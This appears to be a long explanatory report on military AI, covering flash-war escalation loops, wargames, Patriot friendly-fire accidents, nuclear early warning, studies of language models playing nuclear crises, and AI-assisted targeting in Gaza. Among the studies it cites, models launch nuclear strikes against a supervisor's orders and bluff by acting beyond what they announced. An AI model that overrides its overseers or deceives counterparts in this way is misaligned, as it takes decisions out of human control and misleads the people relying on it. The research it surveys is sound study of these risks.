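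In the Second World War, "hyperwar" suggested a war fought in many parts of the globe at once, as Husain and Allen explain in *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*. In their version, people set broad aims while machines plan, act and adapt. They argue that a tired commander falls back on snap judgments, but anyone can copy software onto cheap hardware and get a practically unlimited supply of decisions. Husain was selling AI, which is reason to discount his enthusiasm somewhat. But in an interview for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), he warned that giving up too much control too soon would endanger safety, and said that the choice to start a war rests with people.

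Some Chinese military writers have a similar idea, the battlefield "singularity". Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college, quoted in Scharre's *Hyperwar*, expects combat to accelerate until the human brain can't keep up and people must hand most decisions to machines. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, attributes the idea only to "certain" Chinese thinkers, and she found no formal Chinese military strategy for AI at the time. She guessed that China's officers would worry about losing control but might be more willing than Americans to remove people from decisions to gain an advantage.

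Scharre's own term, "flash war", describes an interaction between two forces and requires automation on both sides. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he compared automated weapons with the trading programs that can make a stock market plunge in minutes. An army could fight a hyperwar, by contrast, against a slow enemy and stay in control throughout.

Commanders have strong reasons to speed up anyway. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the Pacific, told a conference in May 2025 that whoever uses better models faster and more widely would win the AI competition with China, Defense One (2025) reports. Scharre reminded Rodriguez that Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, had asked what the United States should do if its rivals hand decisions to "Terminators" that decide badly but faster.

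### The crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling that afternoon. At 2:32 a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. It used a program that sold 9 percent of the number of contracts the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms avoid holding anything for long, so they soon began selling, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they had at the start. This raised the volume of trading, and because the fund's program measured volume, it sold faster, and prices fell faster too. Many other firms had designed their programs to shut down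 when prices moved strangely. When those programs stopped, so many buyers disappeared that a few well-known shares sold for a cent.

At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and by about three o'clock most prices had recovered. Economists still argue about how much the fund's order mattered, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders.

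A similar sequence could occur with two navies' armed drones in place of the trading firms, during a crisis over disputed islands. In this scenario, both navies are already on alert, just as traders were already nervous. One navy gives its drones an ordinary order with a badly chosen rule, which is to send more patrols whenever more foreign drones are nearby. The other navy has a similar rule, so every increase produces another, and neither rule accounts for the other side's intentions. In the crowd, one drone's software treats a near-collision as an attack and fires. The other navy's drones fire back, because both navies have programmed their drones to return fire.

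The shutdown of the trading programs has no good counterpart in war, because it made the fall in prices worse, whereas a drone that stops shooting makes a fight smaller, though its owner may lose the drone. War also has no counterpart to the Chicago exchange, which could stop everyone because all the traders used its computers and had accepted its rules. After the crash, regulators added automatic "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a single share if its price moves too far too fast. Two navies have no shared operator that could halt them both in this way. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 of the strangest trades, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

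Other differences make a flash war less likely than a crash. A sell order costs almost nothing and arrives at once, but a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second needs nearly seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres. Ships also run out of missiles, and officers usually have orders not to widen a fight without permission. These limits are weaker at close range, and when radar detects a launch early enough for the other side to respond while the missile is still in the air. Distance and ammunition hardly matter in cyberspace, where Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest.

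### What speed does to a feedback loop

A simple model can help separate the effects of speed and aggression. Suppose each side answers the other's last action with one *k* times as strong. If the opening shot has strength 1, the first reply has strength *k* and the second *k*². Suppose also that a reply comes every two seconds and that no person can act for the first minute. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *k* for a real force.

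With *k* = 1.2, each reply is 20 percent stronger than the attack it answers. Thirty replies fit into the minute, and the last is 1.2³⁰, or about 237, times as strong as the opening shot. With *k* = 0.9 and machines of the same speed, the thirtieth reply has about 4 percent of the opening shot's strength, and the fight has nearly died away. Speed matters because it determines how many replies fit into the minute. With *k* = 1.2 and a reply every 20 seconds, only three fit, and the last is 1.7 times as strong as the opening shot.

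Running out of ammunition would stop the growth sooner. If one destroyer opens by firing a single missile at another, and each carries 96, both run out after about 40 seconds. Two fleets could keep firing for longer.

Now suppose both navies cap automatic replies at five times the strength of the opening shot. The exchange reaches the cap at the ninth reply, after 18 seconds, and continues at that strength. Over the minute, the two sides' combined fire is about 130 times the opening shot, compared with about 1,400 times without the cap. If each side may instead reply only three times before a person must approve the next shot, the automatic exchange ends after 12 seconds, and the last reply is about three times as strong as the opening shot.

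A cap on the force of replies helps even if only one side has it. If one side never replies above 5, the uncapped side answers with 6, gets 5 back, and answers with 6 again, so the fighting stops escalating. This assumes that each side only responds to the other, and a government that wants a bigger war can still escalate, whatever its enemy's software does.

Some experts reached a similar conclusion in a crisis game run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Scharre works, and the Hoover Institution. The game was set around 2030, with the United States and China sending large uncrewed forces into the South China Sea. According to Breaking Defense, the players thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated.

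Such a loop can form without any shots. In a thought experiment in United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, Tshilidzi Marwala describes software that estimates a 70 percent chance of enemy aggression and puts its own side's forces on a defensive footing. The enemy's software classifies this as preparation for an attack and raises its own side's alert level, which seems to confirm the first estimate. Neither distance nor ammunition slows this exchange. The loop breaks if someone on either side doubts the estimate and has time to check it.

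### RAND's wargame

The best-known attempt to play out such a conflict is *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. In its scenario, China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it, and all four had autonomous weapons. Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

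An account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, describes the moves. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The Americans used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system, but this did little harm because the carrier was not very modern. The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous, and China only watched. China next followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.

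In the wargame, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first human deaths. Wong recalls that the game was different afterwards. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, causing casualties, and declared victory when the ships withdrew. The Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had continued.

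RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but the moves as described only modestly support that conclusion. Much of the trouble came from misunderstandings, such as confusion over the blockade, and from the players' readiness to destroy uncrewed machines. The first deaths followed a decision by the side that had mostly kept people in charge. This looks more like an ordinary crisis, made harder to interpret by machines, than a flash war.

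RAND argues that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, which was roughly the American and Japanese approach in the game. It is most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, which was closer to China's approach. But the safer approach left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves, which is one reason a government might not choose it. Players also gave their machines more autonomy to signal resolve. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals that an enemy wants to back down.

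This was one game, and different players might have made different choices. RAND calls the work exploratory. Players talking through their moves also can't reproduce an exchange that is over in a minute. As War on the Rocks explains, a game played once or twice is valuable partly for showing how and why players make decisions. RAND's game is therefore useful for identifying dangers, but not for estimating how likely they are.

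CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more controlled experiment from early 2023, in which crisis games were run as a randomised trial. The trial varied the rival power's level of AI and found no observable effect on the players' strategies. This is evidence against the idea that AI by itself makes leaders reckless, but the trial did not test what happens after leaders have deployed weapons that react to each other. Researchers have since also put language models into crisis games, mainly to study nuclear escalation.

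### Supervising the Patriot

The United States has experience with people supervising a weapon that works in seconds, the Patriot air-defence system. Its crews can use a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must approve each shot, or an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a psychologist who has worked with air-defence systems for more than 35 years, describes how engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, in skies full of aircraft, and its software was bad at handling ambiguous cases. The army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles came in too fast for people to control each step, and the army came away trusting the mode too much.

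During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 24 March, one battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. Its software mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, and the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft also failed, as it often had in training. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), the battery was in semi-automatic mode and the operator accepted the wrong identification.

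As an improvised safeguard, commanders then kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Soon afterwards, radar interference created a false missile track. An officer ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing its pilot.

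Hawley counts two hits on friendly aircraft among the Patriots' 11 missile engagements in that war. A board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. A general identified the underlying problem when he asked how to keep people vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

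No enemy was responding to the Patriots' fire, so these incidents don't show whether a feedback loop would develop. But they are good evidence that an operator's veto may be of little use if the operator misunderstands what the system is doing. More time doesn't always correct the misunderstanding. Scharre compares the Patriot accidents with the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators needed two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open. He also warns that thousands of weapons running the same program may all make the same mistake at once, whereas people in the same situation tend to make different ones.

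Ordinary equipment can fail this way too. After the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in 2017, the US Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on experienced operators. *Machine Failing* (2024) quotes the review and warns that an accident at sea could be among the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China.

### Why it may take decades

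Political leaders still have a say in whether an accident becomes a war. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had one of the most automated combat systems of its day, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The two governments did not go to war over it. Sceptics can reasonably expect most disasters caused by machines to end similarly, with anger, denials and perhaps compensation.

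*AI and Autonomy in War*, by the American research organisation CNA, argues that many popular fears ignore the larger process in which armies use weapons, with people planning and authorising attacks. CNA judged the resulting risk to be low. But it measured risk by civilian casualties and friendly fire, so its finding is weak evidence about escalation between states. A later RAND study for the US Air Force found that individual technologies contribute to failures of deterrence but are rarely the main cause. It concluded that a greater danger was several technologies together aggravating older causes of war, possibly within two decades.

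Even Scharre thinks a battlefield beyond human control is unlikely in the near or medium term. He expects the shift, if it comes, to take decades, and he told Rodriguez much the same in October 2025. Armies have to buy the machines, reorganise around them and find out what works, and mud, broken equipment and late deliveries slow real battles. The American plans for autonomous commands could make the shift happen sooner. Scharre's estimate also applies only to whole battlefields, so it doesn't rule out a much earlier loss of control in missile defence, cyberwarfare or a clash between two groups of ships.

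Fighting since 2025 has included many faster strikes but no known flash war. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, used hundreds of drones against each other. The fighting grew over four days as leaders chose new targets, and it stopped after senior officers spoke on a hotline. That fits the sceptics' view, but it is weak evidence because few if any of the drones could respond to the other side's fire on their own.

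In Ukraine, target lock helps a drone finish an attack that a person has started. It isn't used to decide whether to retaliate for an earlier attack, and retaliation drives the feedback loop. The war as a whole has not sped up either. Scharre notes that the front hardly moves, partly because drones spot any force gathering for an assault. The evidence that a flash war could happen therefore remains indirect: the loop is simple and plausible, people supervise fast weapons badly, and armies are building more of them.

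### Circuit breakers for combat

A battle has no equivalent of a stock exchange that can halt trading, so each side would have to build limits into its own weapons. The most promising limit is on automatic return fire. A navy could let its ships shoot down incoming missiles automatically but require a person to approve any attack on whoever launched them. Intercepting a missile kills nobody and gives the enemy little to retaliate for. In RAND's wargame, fully autonomous missile defences provoked no response from China.

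Under this rule, a ship waiting for approval may lose its chance to destroy a launcher before the next salvo. Governments may also want an enemy to believe that punishment will be immediate. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that speed can make a threat more credible but can also weaken the reassurance that an enemy who backs down will be spared, because nobody may be able to stop the attack in time.

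Governments could also require human approval at set thresholds, such as a certain number of shots, entry into a new area or the first attack on a crewed vessel. The last seems especially sensible given how RAND's game changed once people had died. An enemy that learns the thresholds could attack just as the other side's weapons stop to wait for permission, so a government might announce that limits exist without saying what they are. The Patriot case suggests that whoever gives the approval must be able to see which mode the weapons are in and what the next order will make them do.

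Marwala calls this general approach "deliberate friction". Besides human approval, he wants limits on how quickly military models can update themselves without oversight, and records that investigators can examine afterwards. The records might help a government show that an attack was an accident, though they would not stop a fight in progress.

Hotlines could help for the same reason, as could agreements between rivals on how their uncrewed craft should behave. A call takes minutes to arrange, so it would come too late for the first minute of the model unless the weapons had already paused. The other side may also refuse to talk, as China did in February 2023 when the Pentagon asked for a call with its defence minister after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

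## Would AI advice make nuclear war more likely?

AI could contribute to a nuclear war by giving a false warning of attack, by giving a leader bad advice, or by launching weapons without anyone's approval. Someone can support using AI for warning, advice or launch without supporting it for the others. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, one speaker argued that AI tools suit almost the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, except for the automatic release of weapons without human supervision. Most nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use the weapons. That promise rules out launch by machine but still allows software to warn a president of incoming missiles or recommend a response.

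### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning equipment indicated that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. As War on the Rocks explains, he doubted the alarm because it showed suspiciously few missiles and because the early-warning radars had not picked them up. He correctly reported a malfunction. The usual explanation is that satellites registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket flames.

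A computer can easily check whether radars and satellites agree. But Petrov's doubt about the number of missiles depended on knowing what an enemy would plausibly do. A country hoping to destroy the Soviet arsenal before it could be used would not begin with a handful of missiles. A programmer could write a rule for that too, but the next false alarm may look wrong in a way that nobody has thought of. Machine learning does not easily solve this problem, because it usually requires huge sets of examples and, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) points out, no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles.

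AI might still make false alarms rarer by processing warning data better, an argument that *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) attributes to optimists about nuclear automation. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on how officers respond. Suppose an old system gives a false alarm every ten years and officers recognise nine out of ten of them. One false alarm per century then reaches the leadership as a real attack. If a new system gives only one false alarm per century, but officers trust it so much that they never question it, one per century still reaches the leadership as a real attack.

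These numbers are invented, but the loss of vigilance is a real possibility. In a study described by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pilots said they would not trust an automated warning of an engine fire without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards described supporting evidence that had not existed. Horowitz told the magazine he fears that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", or that there is no Petrov.

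If Petrov had passed the alarm on, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to believe it, and nobody knows what they would have done.

### The first games with language models

Most of the evidence about AI advice comes from games played by large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put copies of the same model in charge of eight imaginary countries. Over 14 simulated days, each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, while another model described the consequences. They tested five models, and each played ten games that started calmly, ten that started with an invasion and ten that started with a cyberattack.

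All five models escalated early on and tended to build up their forces, although they could have disarmed. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7 percent for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. The explanation it generated for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it."

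The training that turns a raw model into a product made a very large difference in this game. This is only partly reassuring, because Rivera and colleagues note that users can undo such training fairly easily. They also thought that people behave more cautiously in similar games, but their own game had no human players.

For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, in a game with no nuclear option. By the second of the game's two moves, a new AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating teams of experts.

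GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, but GPT-4 matched them on only ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so later writers oversimplify when they cite this experiment as showing that models are more warlike. The experts were often aggressive too. After a de-escalatory first move, the chance of an aggressive second move was about 65 percent for the human teams, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and 86 percent for GPT-4o.

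The models' response to instructions is more worrying. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. The model may have given too much weight to protecting American lives, which ranked higher on the president's list. Whether the researchers described a team's members as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" also made no measurable difference, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use such a model to predict how a cautious opponent would react.

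These models are now several generations old, but tests of later ones have not settled the question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues on 12 later models. In some cases in the experiment, models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and models with stronger reasoning were not safer.

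### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), published in February by a strategist at King's College London, describes a much longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

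On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, arranged on a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each rung had a number that the models couldn't see, such as 0 for returning to pre-crisis positions, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out war. The eight rungs with negative numbers were concessions of various sizes.

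Payne could measure bluffing because announcements and actions were separate. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, which made it look reliable. But in the middle of the ladder, its actions went further than its announcements 70 percent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall.

The game also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a rung at or above nuclear signalling, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would move the choice up by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident learned that the escalation was accidental. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. Opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression.

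The table shows the percentage of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level. A game that a model played against itself counts as two, one for each side.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 79 | 29 | 7 |
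| GPT-5.2 | 93 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 95 percent of the games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the ladder ranks *threatening* to destroy cities (850) and giving a final warning (950) above *carrying out* a limited strike (450), so a model that went straight to a threat would count as having passed the level of a strike. Models made such threats three times when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon, so 95 percent is best read as an upper limit on the share of games in which someone fired one.

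The figures for all-out war also need careful interpretation because they include accidents. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games without choosing it. It chose the final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the program raised both choices to 1,000, the level for all-out war. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game.

GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate much further when games had a deadline. In games without one, its median peak escalation was 175, the level for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against the other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, its median peak was 900 and it won six of eight. It reached the level of a limited strike in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one, so testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look cautious.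 In one game it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", and chose a nuclear strike.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing, though losing models sometimes became less violent. The mildest option they chose, returning to pre-crisis positions, accounted for about 7 percent of moves. Opponents backed off after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

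### What the game rewarded

The game's rules explain part of this. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that conceded therefore almost always lost territory. A side that launched an all-out nuclear attack could win outright unless its opponent did the same on that turn, and the millions of deaths didn't count against it. The models had no access to the numbers on the rungs, but they did have the results of earlier turns.

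The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, backing down would make allies defect. Another described an imminent attack and included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A third mentioned the nuclear taboo but added that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, most of them more desperate, so the stakes may explain the change in GPT-5.2 as much as the deadlines do. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two.

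But the rules can't explain why the models differed so much under identical conditions. When Claude played itself, the game went nuclear on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns in another scenario without going beyond nuclear signalling. Real leaders also face deadlines, nervous allies and the fear of being overthrown. A frightened staff officer might describe a crisis in much the same language as these prompts, so it is useful to know whether such language can lead a model to choose a nuclear strike.

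The tournament can't show how often models would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis, because it included only 21 games and no human players. People might also have used nuclear weapons in a game where doing so could win and nobody would die. Lamparth and colleagues cite historical work on early American wargames in which replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use, but those programs had little in common with today's language models.

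### Advice without a contest

An experiment from August 2026 did not involve winning or losing. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models what a government should do in each. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has worked on decision software for the American military. In the 76 scenarios about crises, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers across all topics.

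Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, appearing in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

The gap between under 2 percent in the benchmark and up to 95 percent in Payne's tournament is smaller than it looks. The benchmark counts single answers, whereas the two sides in a tournament game made about 31 choices between them. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of games would include at least one. The remaining difference could come from the scoring, the desperate scenarios, the different models, or the tendency of each escalation to lead to another. The benchmark provides little evidence about escalation of this kind because each question stands alone.

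The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who wanted support for a nuclear threat could often get it by asking again. Even the most consistent model on these questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the most likely to recommend nuclear use, though it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

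The models' advice depended more on which country they were advising than on added statements about the stakes. In otherwise identical scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, with no clear increase for most models. Some of the differences between countries may reflect their actual policies. For example, in a sample the researchers reviewed, a quarter of the answers advising China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

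A fixed list of options can hide what a model would otherwise recommend. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 percent of answers about crises. On arms control, where the only choices had been to cooperate or not, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on conditions. Payne's ladder did not let models offer a concession in return for something, and his finding that they never make concessions might change if it did.

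Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts either, so we don't know whether threatening nuclear force in a fifth of such crises is reckless or close to what human strategists would advise.

### Can a better prompt fix it?

Changes in wording and settings might also make a model less aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested this with a small model, Mistral-7B, in the calm opening of Rivera's game. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its word choices, almost to zero reduced the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before it acted reduced the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 percent.

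Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that some of the alarming behaviour in earlier games came from careless use. But they tested one model in ten games per setting, without the deadlines and threats to survival that made a large difference in Payne's tournament. They also measured only escalation, so a model that recommended surrender every time would have scored very well.

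A model's advice can also depend on the language it reasons in. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen et al., 2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Changing the language might therefore be a simple safeguard, but the finding also suggests that these models' advice does not reflect a settled judgment about the crisis.

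### Advisers whom leaders can ignore

In most of these games, the models acted as the government. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that using nuclear weapons will always depend on political and military decisions, so AI does not have the role it was given in the studies and never will. Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Leaders have also overruled aggressive advisers. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American military chiefs urged President Kennedy to bomb Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade.

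But Kennedy had days to argue about it. A president who hears that missiles are on their way may have less than half an hour, and is more likely to rely on whatever advice is available. Software can also influence a decision without recommending anything, by helping to write the list of options or to summarise what the enemy seems to be doing. Staff usually give a leader only a short list, and the leader is unlikely to choose an option that isn't on it.

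AI could come to influence nuclear advice without anyone deciding to appoint it as an adviser. Fujimoto and Benz describe the Pentagon's plan for a network that uses AI to sort information from every part of the armed forces. One aim of the plan is to connect nuclear command to this network, so an assessment produced for a conventional battle could reach the people advising on nuclear weapons.

None of these experiments tested whether a model's recommendation changes a person's decision, so how much influence AI advice would have is still a guess. I expect the effect to be small when leaders have time and trusted human advisers, and larger when a warning and a recommendation arrive together from systems that have usually been right.

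### Threats that nobody can call back

A government might also give a machine control over nuclear launch because the danger could make its threats more believable. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO, which has promised to defend Estonia, intervenes. NATO may not believe the threat, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation against Russia. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Putting a computer in charge of launching would have a similar effect, because it would launch even if doing so were suicidal.

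They tested the idea with the Estonian scenario, set in 2030. Participants read that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept control of the launch decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

In a survey of 800 members of the British public, those who read about the automated threat rated the chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line about 12 percentage points higher than other respondents did. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 11 percent of the others. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out the explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

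The 117 members of the British parliament responded differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, so automation did not make the threat more credible to them, but they were about nine points less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate, since nobody can reason with a computer, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the sample was small and the finding needs to be replicated.

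Even a modest effect could tempt a leader, because the advantage would come immediately, during a crisis the leader badly wants to win, while the risk of a catastrophic error would be spread over the whole time the system stayed on. Some people already advocate automation for defensive reasons. In War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand" system to deter a nuclear attack.

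The surveys probably made automated threats look more useful than they would be, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemies that it had given up control and had no hidden off switch. Showing them how the system worked might help, but would also give them clues about how to disable or deceive it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the West, so it could hardly have made Soviet threats more believable.

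In the scenario, the Russian computer launches as soon as early-warning equipment detects an incoming NATO missile or strike aircraft. A false alarm would therefore start a nuclear war, because no one could question it as Petrov did in 1983. NATO might also respond to the threat by automating its own weapons, and then neither side could back down.

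## What has AI-assisted targeting meant for civilians so far?

Armies have used AI to help pick thousands of targets in Gaza and Iran, and the bombing killed many civilians. It is hard to know how many of them would have lived if officers had worked without the software, because in both wars commanders wanted a huge number of strikes in a short time. In Gaza, they had also raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept.

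### From data to a strike

A target-recommendation system starts with data such as phone records, intercepted messages and drone video. If it looks for people, engineers give it examples of known fighters, and the software identifies what they have in common. It then scores everyone else by how closely they match. Officers choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it goes on a list. A person is supposed to review each name. If the reviewer approves, others locate the target, estimate how many civilians are nearby, choose a weapon and attack. Systems that look for buildings or vehicles follow similar steps.

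The choice of threshold matters a great deal when fighters are a small part of the population. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system scores a million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A strict threshold flags 60 percent of the fighters and 0.2 percent of the civilians, a middle one flags 80 percent and 1 percent, and a loose one flags 90 percent and 10 percent.

| Threshold | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Civilians as a share of the list |
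|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18,000 | 1,940 | 10% |
| Middle | 24,000 | 9,700 | 29% |
| Loose | 27,000 | 97,000 | 78% |

An army could truthfully call the system "90 percent accurate" at either the loose or the strict threshold. At the loose threshold, it classifies 90 percent of the population correctly, but more than three quarters of the people on its list are civilians. At the strict threshold, 90 percent of the people on the list are fighters. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 3,000 fighters and about 87,000 civilians to the list, so officers who keep demanding more names will get a list with a larger share of civilians.

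### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military has reportedly used one system, the Gospel, to list buildings and other structures in Gaza, and another, Lavender, to list people. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, as saying that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a new AI-based targeting centre produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. It also quotes a source from the centre, who said that staff had no time to look into a target in depth and that superiors judged them by how many targets they generated.

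The war in Gaza began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. By mid-December, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The Israeli military said the Gospel, an AI system, helped it find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

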